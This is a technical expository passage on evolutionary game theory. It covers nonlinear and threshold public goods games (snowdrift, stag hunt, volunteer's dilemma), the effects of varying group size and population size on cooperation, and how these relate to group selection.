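In the linear prisoner's dilemma, the gains are always negative, so everybody ends up defecting. In the snowdrift game, the gains change sign once, from positive to negative, so there is a single stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. This would still be true if cooperators divided the work unequally or each bore the full cost, as long as a lone cooperator had a net benefit and every additional one bore some cost.

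When the signs run minus, plus, minus, the outcome depends on the maximum of the average advantage. If that maximum is negative, defectors always win. If it is positive, the average advantage crosses zero twice, at an unstable point x_L and a stable point x_R. A population that starts below x_L loses its cooperators, and one that starts above x_L settles at x_R.

The classification assumes the replicator equation, so it may not hold under other rules such as copy-if-better.

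### Diminishing and increasing returns

Suppose that every cooperator pays c, and that everybody in a group with i cooperators receives a benefit B(i). The gain from switching is then

d_j = B(j+1) − B(j) − c.

With diminishing returns, each extra cooperator adds less than the one before, so the gains fall along the list and can change sign only from positive to negative. A stable mixture exists if the first cooperator adds more than c and the last adds less. With increasing returns, the gains rise, and if they change sign, the population ends up all cooperators or all defectors. Uzi Motro proved both results in 1991 without Bernstein polynomials.

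Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, cover both cases with one additional parameter, w. The first cooperator adds rc/N to everyone's payoff, the second adds w times as much, and the j-th adds wʲ⁻¹ times as much. When w = 1, the game is the linear public goods game. Yeast cells that release a food-digesting enzyme may fit w < 1, because extra food matters less once the cells have enough to survive. Some enzyme reactions speed up faster than the enzyme's concentration rises, which corresponds to w > 1.

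The gains are d_j = (rc/N)wʲ − c, and the binomial theorem turns their average into

f_C − f_D = (rc/N)(1 − x + wx)ᴺ⁻¹ − c.

This is zero at x* = [1 − (N/r)^(1/(N−1))]/(1 − w), if this value lies between 0 and 1. The table shows the four possible outcomes in groups of five with c = 2.

| r | w | Gains from switching | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.40, −0.72, −0.98, −1.18, −1.34 | all defect |
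| 8 | 0.8 | 1.20, 0.56, 0.05, −0.36, −0.69 | 55% cooperate |
| 4 | 1.2 | −0.40, −0.08, 0.30, 0.76, 1.32 | all cooperate if more than 29% do at the start, otherwise all defect |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.20, 1.84, 2.61, 3.53, 4.64 | all cooperate |

Cooperators and defectors coexist in the second row, as they do in the snowdrift game. Archetti and Scheuring point out that they coexist here because the benefit levels off, whereas in the snowdrift game they coexist because cooperators share a cost.

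If a player's return from the first contribution does not change as groups grow, a larger group adds gains to the end of the list. In the second row, the first three gains are positive and the fourth is negative, so cooperators would take over in groups of two or three and coexist with defectors in larger ones. In the third row, the first two gains are negative, so cooperators would die out in pairs but could take over in groups of three or more if enough of them are present at the start.

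The gains lie on a straight line in the model by Hauert and McAvoy, whose multiplication factor changes steadily from r_1 for a lone contributor to r_N for a full group:

d_j = c[r_1 + 2j(r_N − r_1)/(N−1)]/N − c.

For a straight line, only the average number of cooperating co-players matters, and this is (N−1)x. The equilibrium is therefore where the line itself crosses zero, at

x* = (N − r_1)/[2(r_N − r_1)].

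If the factor falls from 8 to 4 in groups of five, the line crosses zero at j = 1.5. Since 1.5 is 37.5% of the four co-players, the population settles at 37.5% cooperators.

With increasing returns, full cooperation can be stable even if the multiplication factor never reaches the group size. Suppose that in groups of eight the factor rises linearly from 3.5 with one contributor to 6.5 with eight. The last player to contribute also raises the return on everyone else's contribution, so that player gets back 1.19c for the c they contribute. Cooperators take over if they start above 75% of the population.

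In *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) model groups that have increasing returns (w = 1 + δ) with probability p and diminishing returns (w = 1 − δ) otherwise. Players don't know which kind of group they are joining. The paper compares this to basketball teams that sign several stars and sometimes win titles but sometimes disappoint.

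In one of their examples, groups have five members, r is 5.1, δ is 0.15 and 40% of groups have increasing returns. The gains, as multiples of c, are 0.020, −0.011, −0.018, −0.004 and 0.033. They change sign twice, and the average advantage also crosses zero twice. A population that starts with few cooperators settles at 22% cooperators, but one that starts above 69% ends up all cooperating. The gains turn positive again because each additional cooperator adds more than the last under increasing returns, while the amount added under diminishing returns can't fall below zero. A larger δ strengthens both effects but can help cooperation overall, even when fewer than half of the groups have increasing returns.

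### S-shaped benefits

Some benefits rise slowly at first, then quickly, and then level off. Archetti and Scheuring expect this S-shape for enzymes whose active sites help each other work. The gains from switching rise and then fall, so they can change sign at most twice.

Suppose each member of a group of five receives 0, 1, 4, 8, 10 or 11 when the group has 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 cooperators. The successive cooperators add 1, 3, 4, 2 and 1. The outcome depends on the cost to each cooperator.

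| Cost c | Gains from switching | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5, 2.5, 3.5, 1.5, 0.5 | all cooperate |
| 2 | −1, 1, 2, 0, −1 | 78% cooperate if more than 14% do at the start, otherwise all defect |
| 3.5 | −2.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5, −2.5 | all defect |
| 5 | −4, −2, −1, −3, −4 | all defect |

At c = 3.5 the list still has two sign changes, but a player gains by cooperating only when exactly two co-players cooperate. Such groups are never common enough for these gains to make up for the losses in other groups. The gains can outweigh the losses only if the cost is below about 2.90, the highest value that the average addition to the benefit reaches at any x. Peña and colleagues prove that every S-shaped benefit has such a critical cost, which earlier authors had shown only for a narrower class of curves.

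Archetti and Scheuring describe a family of S-shaped curves that differ in steepness. Very flat curves give the linear public goods game, and very steep ones give a threshold game, in which the group gets nothing below the threshold and everything above it. They find that steepness has little effect on where the mixtures lie unless the curve is almost straight. A threshold game may therefore be a good approximation for many real public goods, and it is easier to analyse.

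### When the job needs several cooperators

One driver may be too slow to clear a road before it snows again. Souza and colleagues therefore require at least M cooperators in the N-player snowdrift game. They also give the example of sandbag walls, which protect a town only if enough people help to build them before the flood arrives. If a group has i cooperators and i is at least M, everybody receives b and each cooperator pays c/i. If there are too few, nobody receives anything, but each cooperator still spends c/M. The gains from switching are

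- −c/M if fewer than M−1 co-players cooperate;
- b − c/M if exactly M−1 co-players cooperate;
- −c/(j + 1) if j ≥ M co-players cooperate.

A player gains from switching to cooperation only when its effort turns failure into success. When M = 1, only the first gain in the list is positive, and the game is the ordinary snowdrift game. When M = N, only the last gain is positive, so the population ends up with all cooperators or all defectors. For any M in between, the gains are negative at first, then positive, then negative again.

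For these intermediate cases, Souza and colleagues proved that a critical cost ratio exists that depends only on N and M. Below this ratio, the game has an unstable point x_L and a stable point x_R, and above it everybody defects. Peña and colleagues call the argument "ingenious but rather involved" and prove the result from only two observations, that the list of gains has two sign changes and that every gain falls as c rises. Their version also covers other ways of dividing the cost, as long as cooperators always bear some of it.

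The smallest example is a group of three that needs two cooperators. In units of b, the gains are −γ/2, 1 − γ/2 and −γ/3. Their average is

(1 − x)²(−γ/2) + 2x(1 − x)(1 − γ/2) + x²(−γ/3) = −γ/2 + 2x − (2 − γ/6)x²,

which is zero at

x = [1 ± √(1 − γ + γ²/12)]/(2 − γ/6).

At γ = 0.5 the two points are x_L = 0.145 and x_R = 0.898. They meet when the expression under the root is zero, at a critical cost ratio of 6 − √24, or about 1.10. The next table compares x_L and x_R with the stable mixture for M = 1.

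| Cost ratio γ | M = 1: stable share | M = 2: x_L | M = 2: x_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.695 | 0.053 | 0.964 |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.145 | 0.898 |
| 0.8 | 0.188 | 0.266 | 0.805 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.388 | 0.703 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| 1.2 | 0 | – | – |

At γ = 0.5, requiring two cooperators instead of one more than doubles the share of cooperators, as long as that share starts above 14.5%. The task also gets done more often, even though it needs more cooperators. The following results are for groups of three with b = 4 and c = 2, once cooperation is established.

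| Cooperators needed | Share needed at the start | Share at the stable point | Groups that succeed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 0.442 | 83% | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.898 | 97% | 3.23 |
| 3 | 0.408 | 1 | 100% | 3.33 |

The threshold helps because it makes individual players harder to replace. When 90% of the population cooperates, a player's help is decisive in 18% of groups if the job needs two people, but in only 1% if it needs one. But cooperators must be more common at the start, or everybody ends up defecting. Souza and colleagues find the same trade-off in groups of 20, where x_L and x_R both rise with M.

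*High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* (2020) challenges the expectation that cooperation is less likely to evolve when a task needs more cooperators. Its examples include predators that must encircle their prey and animals that defend a territory together.

### How cooperation survives when the cost exceeds the benefit

With M = 2, cooperation is possible between γ = 1 and γ = 1.10, even though c exceeds the benefit b to any one player, because no cooperator ever bears more than c/2. At the critical ratio that share is 0.55b, and a player whose help is decisive gets b in return. The group also benefits, because its three members receive 3b between them. In the ordinary snowdrift game, cooperation is impossible in this range because a lone cooperator would have to bear all of c.

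The critical ratio is nevertheless well below 2, the ratio at which c/2 equals b. A player's help is decisive when exactly one of its two co-players cooperates, which happens at most half the time. Cooperating therefore adds at most b/2 to a player's average benefit, and the average contribution can't exceed b/2 either. At the critical point, the added benefit and the average contribution are both about 0.495b.

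Archetti and Scheuring review a version in which each cooperator always pays the full c. The gains are then −c, b − c and −c, and the two points are

x = 1/2 ± (1/2)√(1 − 2c/b).

They exist only if c is below b/2. The highest cost each cooperator can bear is therefore almost the same in both versions, 0.5b here and 0.55b when cooperators share the cost. The total cost can exceed b mainly because at least two players contribute to it.

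In larger groups, a threshold can raise or lower the critical ratio. If a group of 20 needs ten cooperators, the critical ratio is almost 2, because each cooperator bears at most a tenth of the total cost. If a very large group needs two, the ratio is about 0.84, compared with 1 when one cooperator is enough, because halving the largest individual cost does not make up for the risk of being the only one to help. Souza and colleagues also find critical ratios below 1 for low thresholds and above 1 for high ones.

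A temporary rise in cost can end cooperation permanently. Suppose a population of cooperators and defectors is at x_R with γ = 1, and γ then rises to 1.2 for long enough that cooperators almost disappear. Lowering γ back to 1, or even to 0.5, will not restore cooperation, because the population is now below x_L. Archetti and Scheuring call this hysteresis, meaning that the outcome depends on the population's history as well as current conditions.

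### The N-player stag hunt

In the two-player stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, so each does best to join the hunt if the other does and to stay out otherwise. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) extends this game to groups by adding a threshold to the linear public goods game. If at least M players contribute, the pot grows by the factor r and everybody gets an equal share. Otherwise, the contributions are lost.

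Their main example is group hunting by lionesses in Etosha National Park, Namibia. Two lionesses attack a herd from the sides and drive it towards one or two others lying in wait. The hunt needs at least three lionesses and works better with four. In the threshold snowdrift game, by contrast, additional cooperators only reduce each other's costs.

The gains from switching are

- −c if fewer than M−1 co-players cooperate;
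- rcM/N − c if exactly M−1 do;
- rc/N − c if M or more do.

The contribution that brings the group to the threshold M releases the whole pot, so it is worth M times as much to the contributor as any later one. If r is above N, the gain from switching to cooperation goes from negative to positive as the number of other cooperators rises, and the population ends up with all cooperators or all defectors. If r is between N/M and N, and M is less than N, the gain goes from negative to positive and back to negative, and a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors is possible.

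Pacheco and colleagues give the example of three people in a boat that two must row. Cooperators' average advantage is c[(r/3)(4x − 3x²) − 1], which peaks at x = 2/3 and is positive there if r is above 2.25. The table compares this game with the linear game without a threshold.

| r | No threshold | Two of three must contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | all defect | all defect |
| 2.5 | all defect | 88% cooperate if more than 46% do at the start, otherwise all defect |
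| 4 | all cooperate | all cooperate if more than 23% do at the start, otherwise all defect |

At r = 2.5, the threshold makes cooperation possible. Its only direct effect is to remove the return from a lone contribution, but this means a second contribution returns 1.67c to the contributor instead of 0.83c. At r = 4, cooperators would have taken over without the threshold, so it only hinders cooperation.

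*Generalized Social Dilemmas* (2018) also includes a stag hunt in which the public good has a fixed size. Contributors beyond the threshold then add nothing and lose c. Full cooperation is therefore unstable, however valuable the good is, unless the threshold equals the group size.

### Paying only if the group succeeds

In the threshold games described so far, cooperators lose something when their group falls short. Peña and colleagues also consider models by the economists Felix Höffler and Florian Herold in which cooperators pay only if the group reaches the threshold. Some crowdfunding sites work this way, charging backers only if a project meets its target.

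The gains before the decisive one are then zero instead of negative. Zeros are ignored when counting sign changes, so the list has only one, from plus to minus, as in the snowdrift game. There is one stable mixture, and the population reaches it from any start that includes some cooperators.

In a group of three that needs two cooperators and shares the cost, the gains become 0, 1 − γ/2 and −γ/3 in units of b. The stable share of cooperators is

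x* = (2 − γ)/(2 − 2γ/3).

At γ = 0.5 this is 0.900, almost the same as the 0.898 without refunds. Refunds hardly affect an established population of cooperators, because few groups fail. Their main effects are to remove the lower point x_L and to raise the critical cost ratio from 1.10 to 2.

Cooperation still starts slowly, since a rare cooperator nearly always ends up in a group that fails, where it earns the same as a defector. With payoffs scaled so that Δ = b, the share of cooperators takes about 34 units of time to rise from 1% to 2%. In the ordinary snowdrift game at the same cost ratio, rare cooperators double in 1.4 units.

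### Repeated games as threshold games

A threshold can also come from the players' strategies. Peña and colleagues analyse a repeated linear public goods game with two types of players. Some never contribute, while others, called reciprocators, contribute in the first round and then continue only if at least m players contributed in the previous round. In groups with fewer than m reciprocators, contributions stop after one round.

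Switching to reciprocation lowers a player's payoff in the first round, and also in later rounds if m co-players already reciprocate. It can raise the player's payoff only if the player is the m-th reciprocator and so keeps the whole group contributing. As the number of reciprocating co-players increases, the gain from switching therefore again changes sign at most twice, from negative to positive and back to negative.

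Take groups of three with r = 2 and m = 2. If T is the average number of rounds after the first, the average advantage of reciprocators is

(c/3)[T(2x − 3x²) − 1].

The term 2x − 3x² is at most 1/3, so reciprocators can persist only if T is above 3. If T is 10, they settle at 61% of the population, provided they start above 5%. More rounds help them because what they lose in the first round stays the same, while the benefit of continued cooperation grows with each round. Van Segbroeck and colleagues also found a critical number of rounds in 2012, using a more complicated analysis.

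### What the signs leave open

The signs of the gains do not show where the mixtures lie. In the snowdrift game, the signs are the same at γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, but cooperators are common in one case and rare in the other. For threshold games in which each cooperator bears the full cost, Archetti and Scheuring's approximation for large groups places the two points on either side of (M−1)/(N−1), the share of cooperators at which a player's help is most likely to be decisive.

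When the gains change sign two or more times, their signs alone don't determine the number of interior equilibria. In the group of three that needs two cooperators, the gains in units of b are −0.50, 0.50 and −0.33 at γ = 1, and −0.60, 0.40 and −0.40 at γ = 1.2. The signs are the same in both cases, but the game has two interior equilibria at γ = 1 and none at γ = 1.2. If the gains change sign three times and the first gain is positive, there is at least one stable interior equilibrium and there may be two.

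Gokhale and Traulsen report that a three-player game whose payoffs are all random draws from the same distribution has two interior equilibria with probability 61/450, or about 13.6%. Each gain in such a game is equally likely to be positive or negative, so a quarter of the lists of gains have two sign changes. Therefore, a little over half of those lists lead to two equilibria.

An upper limit can still be useful. Hauert and colleagues also studied a game in which cooperators and defectors benefit differently from the same public good, perhaps because their bodies use it with different efficiency. Each additional cooperator adds w times as much as the previous one for cooperators, but v times as much for defectors. Peña and colleagues show that this game has at most two mixtures in groups of any size, not up to N−1 as Hauert and colleagues thought. The step from d_j to d_(j+1) is proportional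 to wʲ⁺¹ − vʲ, which changes sign at most once as j increases. The gains can therefore switch between rising and falling only once, so they change sign at most twice.

The sizes of the gains also matter in finite populations, where chance can carry either strategy to 100%. For large populations under weak selection, Gokhale and Traulsen give the condition for a single cooperator to be more likely to take over a population of defectors than the reverse. In terms of the gains, it is that d_0 to d_(N−1) add up to more than zero. If every cooperator pays c, all the intermediate benefits cancel in this sum, leaving

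B(N) − B(0) − Nc.

Only the benefits with no cooperators and with a full group remain in the sum. This explains why Wang and colleagues found that, under weak selection and rare random switching, only the multiplication factor for a full group matters. In the S-shaped example with c = 2, the sum is 11 − 10 = 1, so over the long run a population under these conditions would spend more time with everybody cooperating than with everybody defecting. A very large population that starts with few cooperators would still lose them all.

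## When group size varies

So far, every group in a population has had the same size N. Real groups vary in size, often greatly. *Group-Size Diversity in Public Goods Games* (Peña, 2011) lists buffaloes, lions, wolves, killer whales and humans among the species with heavily skewed group sizes. To predict what happens in such a population, a modeller has to average payoffs over group sizes as well as group compositions. The two ways to do this can give very different answers.

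### Counting groups or counting players

Let p_N be the share of groups that have N members, and m the mean group size.

*The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* uses a group-weighted average, in which the modeller picks a focal player, draws a group size N with probability p_N, and then draws N−1 co-players. Peña uses a player-weighted average, in which the modeller picks the focal player after everyone has joined a group. Larger groups contain more players, so the focal player is in a group of size N with probability Np_N/m, where m is the mean group size.

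Suppose half of all groups are pairs and half are isolates, players on their own. A hundred groups then contain 150 players, 50 of them alone. The chance of being alone is 1/2 in the group-weighted average and 1/3 in the player-weighted average.

In the snowdrift game, an isolate earns b − c by clearing the road and nothing by staying in the car. If s is the chance of being in a pair, the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors are

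F_C = b − c + sxc/2,

F_D = sxb,

and they are equal at

x* = (1 − γ)/[s(1 − γ/2)].

At γ = 0.8, a third of the population cooperates if everybody is in pairs. With half isolates and half pairs, the share rises to 2/3 using the group-weighted average and 1/2 using the player-weighted average. Everybody cooperates when the cost ratio γ falls to 2/3 with the group-weighted average, or to 1/2 with the player-weighted one.

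The player-weighted average is correct if payoffs come from the groups that people are actually in. The group-weighted average suits a model in which each focal player gets a separate draw of a group and its size. Researchers who watch pedestrians on a sidewalk usually report the fraction of groups of each size, as *The Impact of Social Attractiveness on Casual Group Formation* (2025) notes. That fraction is p_N, which overstates how often a person is alone.

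### Casual groups

Fontanari and Santos take their group sizes from a model that sociologists developed in the early 1960s for casual groups, the short-lived groups that people form and leave freely. Isolates join groups or other isolates at rate λ, and group members leave at rate μ to become isolates again. The sizes settle into a distribution that depends on the ratio κ = λ/μ and on which groups attract isolates:

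- If isolates join every group at the same rate, p_N = [ln(1 + κ)]ᴺ/(κN!). This is a Poisson distribution without the groups of size zero, and it fits counts of pedestrians, shoppers and children on playgrounds.
- If a group's attractiveness is proportional to its size, p_N = [κ/(1 + κ)]ᴺ/[N ln(1 + κ)]. This is the logarithmic series distribution, which has more very large groups. Fontanari and Santos consider it more realistic in light of recent data on face-to-face contacts.
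- If isolates join only other isolates, the population consists of isolates and pairs, with p_1 = 1/(1 + κ/2).

People play the snowdrift game throughout, and they change groups much faster than they change strategies. Each strategy's payoff therefore averages over the whole distribution of group sizes before the share of cooperators has time to change. Cooperators and defectors join and leave groups at the same rates, so cooperators have no special tendency to end up together.

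### When everybody cooperates

Suppose that nearly everybody cooperates. A cooperator in a group of N pays c/N. A rare defector gets b for free in any group of two or more, but gets nothing when alone. With the group-weighted average, cooperators earn more if

b − c Σ p_N/N > b(1 − p_1).

A population of cooperators is therefore stable if γ is below a critical value γ_c, where

1/γ_c = (1/p_1) Σ p_N/N.

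For half isolates and half pairs, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, which gives γ_c = 2/3 as before. If group sizes from one to five are equally common, γ_c is 0.44.

If nobody is ever alone, p_1 is zero and no positive cost ratio meets the condition. This is because a defector in a population of cooperators earns more than they do whenever someone else is there to clear the road, and earns less only when alone. Fontanari and Santos credit the condition to Xu and Hui, who derived it in 2022 for evenly spread group sizes. Fontanari and Santos's derivation is simpler and covers every distribution.

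With the player-weighted average, a defector is alone with probability p_1/m, and a cooperator's average cost is c/m. The mean group size m cancels, so γ_c is p_1. The table compares the three joining rules at κ = 5.

| Isolates join | Mean group size | Groups that are isolates | γ_c, group-weighted | γ_c, player-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| only other isolates | 1.71 | 29% | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| all groups equally | 2.15 | 36% | 0.59 | 0.36 |
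| groups in proportion to their size | 2.79 | 47% | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Full cooperation is stable over the widest range of costs under the rule with the largest groups, even though cooperators do worse in large groups when the size is fixed. The share of people who are alone is 1/(1 + κ), or one in six, under all three rules. When the other five sixths gather in larger groups, there are fewer groups in total, so groups of one make up a larger share of them.

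As κ increases, groups grow and γ_c falls. It falls to zero for the Poisson distribution and for isolates and pairs, but not for the logarithmic distribution. There, p_N/p_1 approaches 1/N, so the condition becomes

1/γ_c = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6.

The critical cost ratio never drops below 6/π², or about 0.61, even as the mean group size grows without limit. At higher cost ratios, some cooperators survive alongside defectors. At γ = 0.8, they make up between 2% and 3% of the population in the limit. In groups of a fixed size, by contrast, the share of cooperators falls towards zero as the size increases.

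This striking result depends on the group-weighted average. At κ = 1,000,000, the mean group has about 72,000 members and only one person in a million is alone, but 7% of the groups are isolates. The group-weighted average therefore gives every player a 7% chance of being alone. Fontanari and Santos point out that γ_c falls to zero with the player-weighted average. The cooperators also disappear. If z stands for κx*, the player-weighted equilibrium satisfies

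γ = z/[(1 + z) ln(1 + z)],

so z depends only on γ, and x* = z/κ shrinks as κ grows. At γ = 0.5 and κ = 100, where the mean group size is about 22, only 4% of the population cooperates, whereas the group-weighted average predicts that everybody does. The player-weighted average seems a better match for casual groups, because a person who keeps moving between groups spends a share Np_N/m of the time in groups of size N.

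### When variation helps cooperators

Variation in group size can also matter when nobody is alone. Suppose that half the population cooperates. A player's help is needed when all co-players defect, which happens with probability 1/2 in a pair, 1/16 in a group of five and 1/128 in a group of eight. If half of all groups are pairs and half are groups of eight, the mean size is still five, but the group-weighted probability is about 1/4 instead of 1/16, because the pairs raise it far more than the groups of eight lower it.

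This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which holds that the average of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. With the group-weighted average, variation favours cooperation if cooperators' advantage, f_C − f_D, is convex in N. Peña shows that, with the player-weighted average, N times the advantage has to be convex.

The next table gives the equilibrium share of cooperators in the snowdrift game for groups of five and for the mixture of pairs and groups of eight.

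| Cost ratio γ | All groups of five | Mixture, group-weighted | Mixture, player-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

In the group-weighted average, the mixture has more cooperators at all three cost ratios. Fontanari and Santos likewise find at least as many cooperators in casual groups as in groups fixed at the mean size. They attribute this to Jensen's inequality, but the snowdrift game does not fully meet the inequality's condition because cooperators' advantage can curve downwards when groups are large.

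In the player-weighted average, the mixture has more cooperators when the cost is low and fewer when it is high. Peña found the same pattern in the volunteer's dilemma, where every volunteer bears the full cost. For groups of at least two with a mean size of five, the switch from more cooperators to fewer occurs at a cost ratio of about 0.20. In the game where each contribution adds w times as much as the one before, variation helps cooperators except when w = 1.

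Peña and Nöldeke (2016), in *Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action*, explain why variation can work in both directions. They distinguish the mean group size from the mean size that players experience, which is

m + (variance of group size)/m.

Players in the mixture experience a mean group size of 5 + 9/5 = 6.8, because four fifths of them are in groups of eight. Varying the sizes therefore also puts the typical player in a larger group, which usually hurts snowdrift cooperators. At γ = 0.5, the share of cooperators is 0.23 in the mixture, but would be 0.18 if all groups had seven members. In this example, variation in experienced size helps cooperators, but the higher mean hurts them more.

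Peña and Nöldeke state their general results in terms of the gains from switching, d_j, which they assume depend only on the number of cooperating co-players. If mean experienced size stays the same, more variation in experienced size favours cooperation when the list of gains is convex and hinders it when the list is concave. Extending these results to variation in group size itself also requires a convex list to be increasing or a concave list to be decreasing. The volunteer's dilemma has gains that are convex but decreasing, and these two properties have opposing effects on cooperation. When cooperators share the cost, as in the snowdrift game, the gains are neither convex nor concave, and Peña and Nöldeke conclude that each distribution needs its own calculation.

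"More variation" here means that one distribution is more spread out than another in a strict mathematical sense, which requires more than a larger variance. In one volunteer's dilemma, two distributions of experienced size have the same mean (4) and the same variance (2.4), but 57% of players volunteer under one and 51% under the other.

Group size does not matter if it does not affect the gain from switching. For example, if each contribution adds a fixed amount β to every member's payoff regardless of group size, the gain is β − c in every group and therefore in any average over group sizes.

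In the linear public goods game, group size does affect the gain, which is rc/N − c. The player-weighted average nevertheless removes this effect, because the weight Np_N/m cancels the division by N:

Σ (Np_N/m)(rc/N − c) = rc/m − c.

Only the mean size matters, as Peña found, but group size does not cancel out in the group-weighted average. In the mixture of pairs and groups of eight, the average of 1/N is 0.3125, so cooperators take over once r exceeds 3.2, compared with 5 in groups of five. Fontanari and Santos state that variation in group size makes no difference to the N-player prisoner's dilemma. With their average, this is true if r is below the size of every group, but it can fail if r exceeds the size of some groups.

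### When players choose how much to contribute

*Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation* (Brännström, Gross and colleagues, 2010) shows the same cancellation in a game where players can invest any amount instead of choosing between cooperation and defection. A player's payoff depends on its own investment and on the average investment in its group. If a player in a group of N invests one unit more, the group's average rises by 1/N. The player-weighted average again cancels this factor, so the investment level at which selection favours neither more nor less investment depends only on the mean group size.

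Variation in group size can still affect whether a population stays at that level. In one simulation with pairs, the population first evolved towards an intermediate investment and then split into high investors and players who invested little or nothing. The population did not split when groups of one and three were equally common, even though the mean group size was still two.

In that game, the payoff is a benefit minus a cost, and a split is possible only if both level off as investment rises. If a player invests far more than others, the last units then add relatively little to either the cost or the benefit. The effect on the benefit is strongest in small groups, where one player has the most influence on the average. More variation gives these groups more influence and makes a split less likely, and enough variation always prevents it. If benefits and costs multiply instead, variation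 can also cause a split. Brännström and colleagues give the example of social amoebae, in which some strains leave others to build the stalk that disperses the spores.

### Trait groups and group selection

Fontanari and Santos see a close match between group games and the trait-group model, which raises the question of whether cooperation in these games spreads by group selection. Wilson (1975), in *A Theory of Group Selection*, defined trait groups as populations that occupy smaller areas than the deme, or local breeding population. Individuals feed, compete or face predators within their trait groups. The groups then disband, and their members mix and form new ones (*Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*).

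To make the parallel exact, Fontanari and Santos rewrite a cooperator's payoff in a group with i cooperators as

b − c/i = (b − c) + (i − 1)c/i.

The first part is the cooperator's effect on itself, and the second is how much the other cooperators reduce its cost. If c is greater than b, the first part is negative and cooperation is strongly altruistic in groups of every size, so no distribution of group sizes can keep cooperators in the population.

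Wilson's approach predicts that altruists do better when groups differ more in composition. Fontanari and Santos see their results as an instance of this, although they acknowledge that the approach cannot predict when everybody will cooperate. The connection is weaker than it looks, because varying group sizes around a given mean raises the variance in composition only if it is averaged over groups rather than players. The share of cooperators in a random group of N has variance x(1 − x)/N. Averaged over groups, this variance is 0.31x(1 − x) for the mixture of pairs and groups of eight, against 0.2x(1 − x) for groups of five. Averaged over players, it is x(1 − x)/m for every distribution of sizes with mean m, and so 0.2x(1 − x) in both cases. The average over players seems the appropriate one, since individuals in Wilson's model live in their trait groups.

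Another objection is that neither model describes group selection in the strict sense, which requires groups themselves to be born and die. Casual groups and trait groups dissolve without leaving offspring groups. Fontanari and Santos respond with the philosopher Samir Okasha's argument that even in most models where groups go extinct and others colonise their territory, the units of interest are ultimately individuals, so the resemblance to the birth and death of organisms may be an illusion.

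Biologists also disagree about how to measure group selection. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, compares two methods, one that divides selection into parts within and between groups and one based on multiple regression, and shows that they classify some cases differently. By the first method, the snowdrift game involves group selection, because groups with at least one cooperator earn more than groups with none.

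The case is weaker if a unit of selection must be an interactor, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes as an entity that interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole, because a casual group breaks up long before its members change their strategies. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* also separates selection between groups from the much stronger claim that groups are adapted as units, which the snowdrift model does not support. The choice of definition does not change the payoffs or the competition between players, so the population settles at the same x*.

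## When the group is a large part of the population

The snowdrift equilibrium x* was derived for a population so large that removing one group hardly changes it. When most adults in a village turn out for the same job, one group can contain most of the population. Cooperators then do worse than the earlier formulas predict, and chance has more influence on which strategy survives.

### Exact payoffs

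With k cooperators in a population of Z and co-players drawn without replacement, a snowdrift cooperator's average payoff is

f_C(k) = b − c × Σ C(k−1, j) C(Z−k, N−1−j)/[(j + 1) C(Z−1, N−1)].

Two identities simplify the sum. C(k−1, j)/(j + 1) equals C(k, j+1)/k, by the same counting argument as in the infinite population, and C(Z−1, N−1) equals (N/Z) C(Z, N). Each term then becomes Z/(kN) times the probability that a random group contains exactly j + 1 cooperators. These probabilities add up to the chance that the group has at least one, which gives the formula already used for a population of 20:

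f_C(k) = b − c × (Z/(kN)) × [1 − C(Z−k, N)/C(Z, N)].

A defector gets b unless all its co-players defect:

f_D(k) = b[1 − C(Z−k−1, N−1)/C(Z−1, N−1)].

A single cooperator (k = 1) has only defectors as co-players and earns b − c. Each defector has that cooperator in its group with probability (N−1)/(Z−1), so defectors average b(N−1)/(Z−1). The cooperator earns more only if

γ < 1 − (N−1)/(Z−1) = (Z−N)/(Z−1).

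In a very large population the limit is 1, as before. In a population of 50 it is 0.61 for groups of 20 and 0.20 for groups of 40.

Cooperators earn more than defectors, f_C(k) > f_D(k), when γ is below the fraction of successful groups with a lone cooperator, multiplied by (Z−N−k+1)/(Z−k). Both the fraction and the factor multiplying it fall as k rises, so once cooperators lose their advantage, adding more of them doesn't restore it. If one cooperator cannot invade, therefore, several together can't either. The table shows the largest number of cooperators, in a population of 50, at which they still earn more than defectors, alongside 50x*, the equilibrium number from the infinite-population formula.

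| Group size N | Highest γ for invasion | γ = 0.2: exact | γ = 0.2: 50x* | γ = 0.5: exact | γ = 0.5: 50x* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 21 | 23.2 | 11 | 13.0 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 10 | 12.5 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 4 | 6.4 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 1 | 3.3 | none | 1.6 |

### The spite effect

With b = 4 and c = 2, a lone cooperator gains 2 by shovelling, whatever the size of the population, but it also helps its competitors. In a population of 50 with groups of 40, it gets 2 while the defectors average 3.18. If it stopped shovelling, it would lose 2 and the others would lose an average of 3.18 each, leaving everyone equal. Defection is then an act of spite, as it can be in the linear game. Souza and colleagues credit William Hamilton with first noticing in 1970 that selection can favour such acts in finite populations.

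The size of the effect follows from comparing a cooperator with one randomly chosen defector. With probability (N−1)/(Z−1), the defector is in the cooperator's group. Both then receive the same benefit, and the cooperator is behind by its cost. The cooperator's contribution can put it ahead only if the defector is elsewhere, which has probability (Z−N)/(Z−1). For any benefit B(i) that everyone in a group with i cooperators receives,

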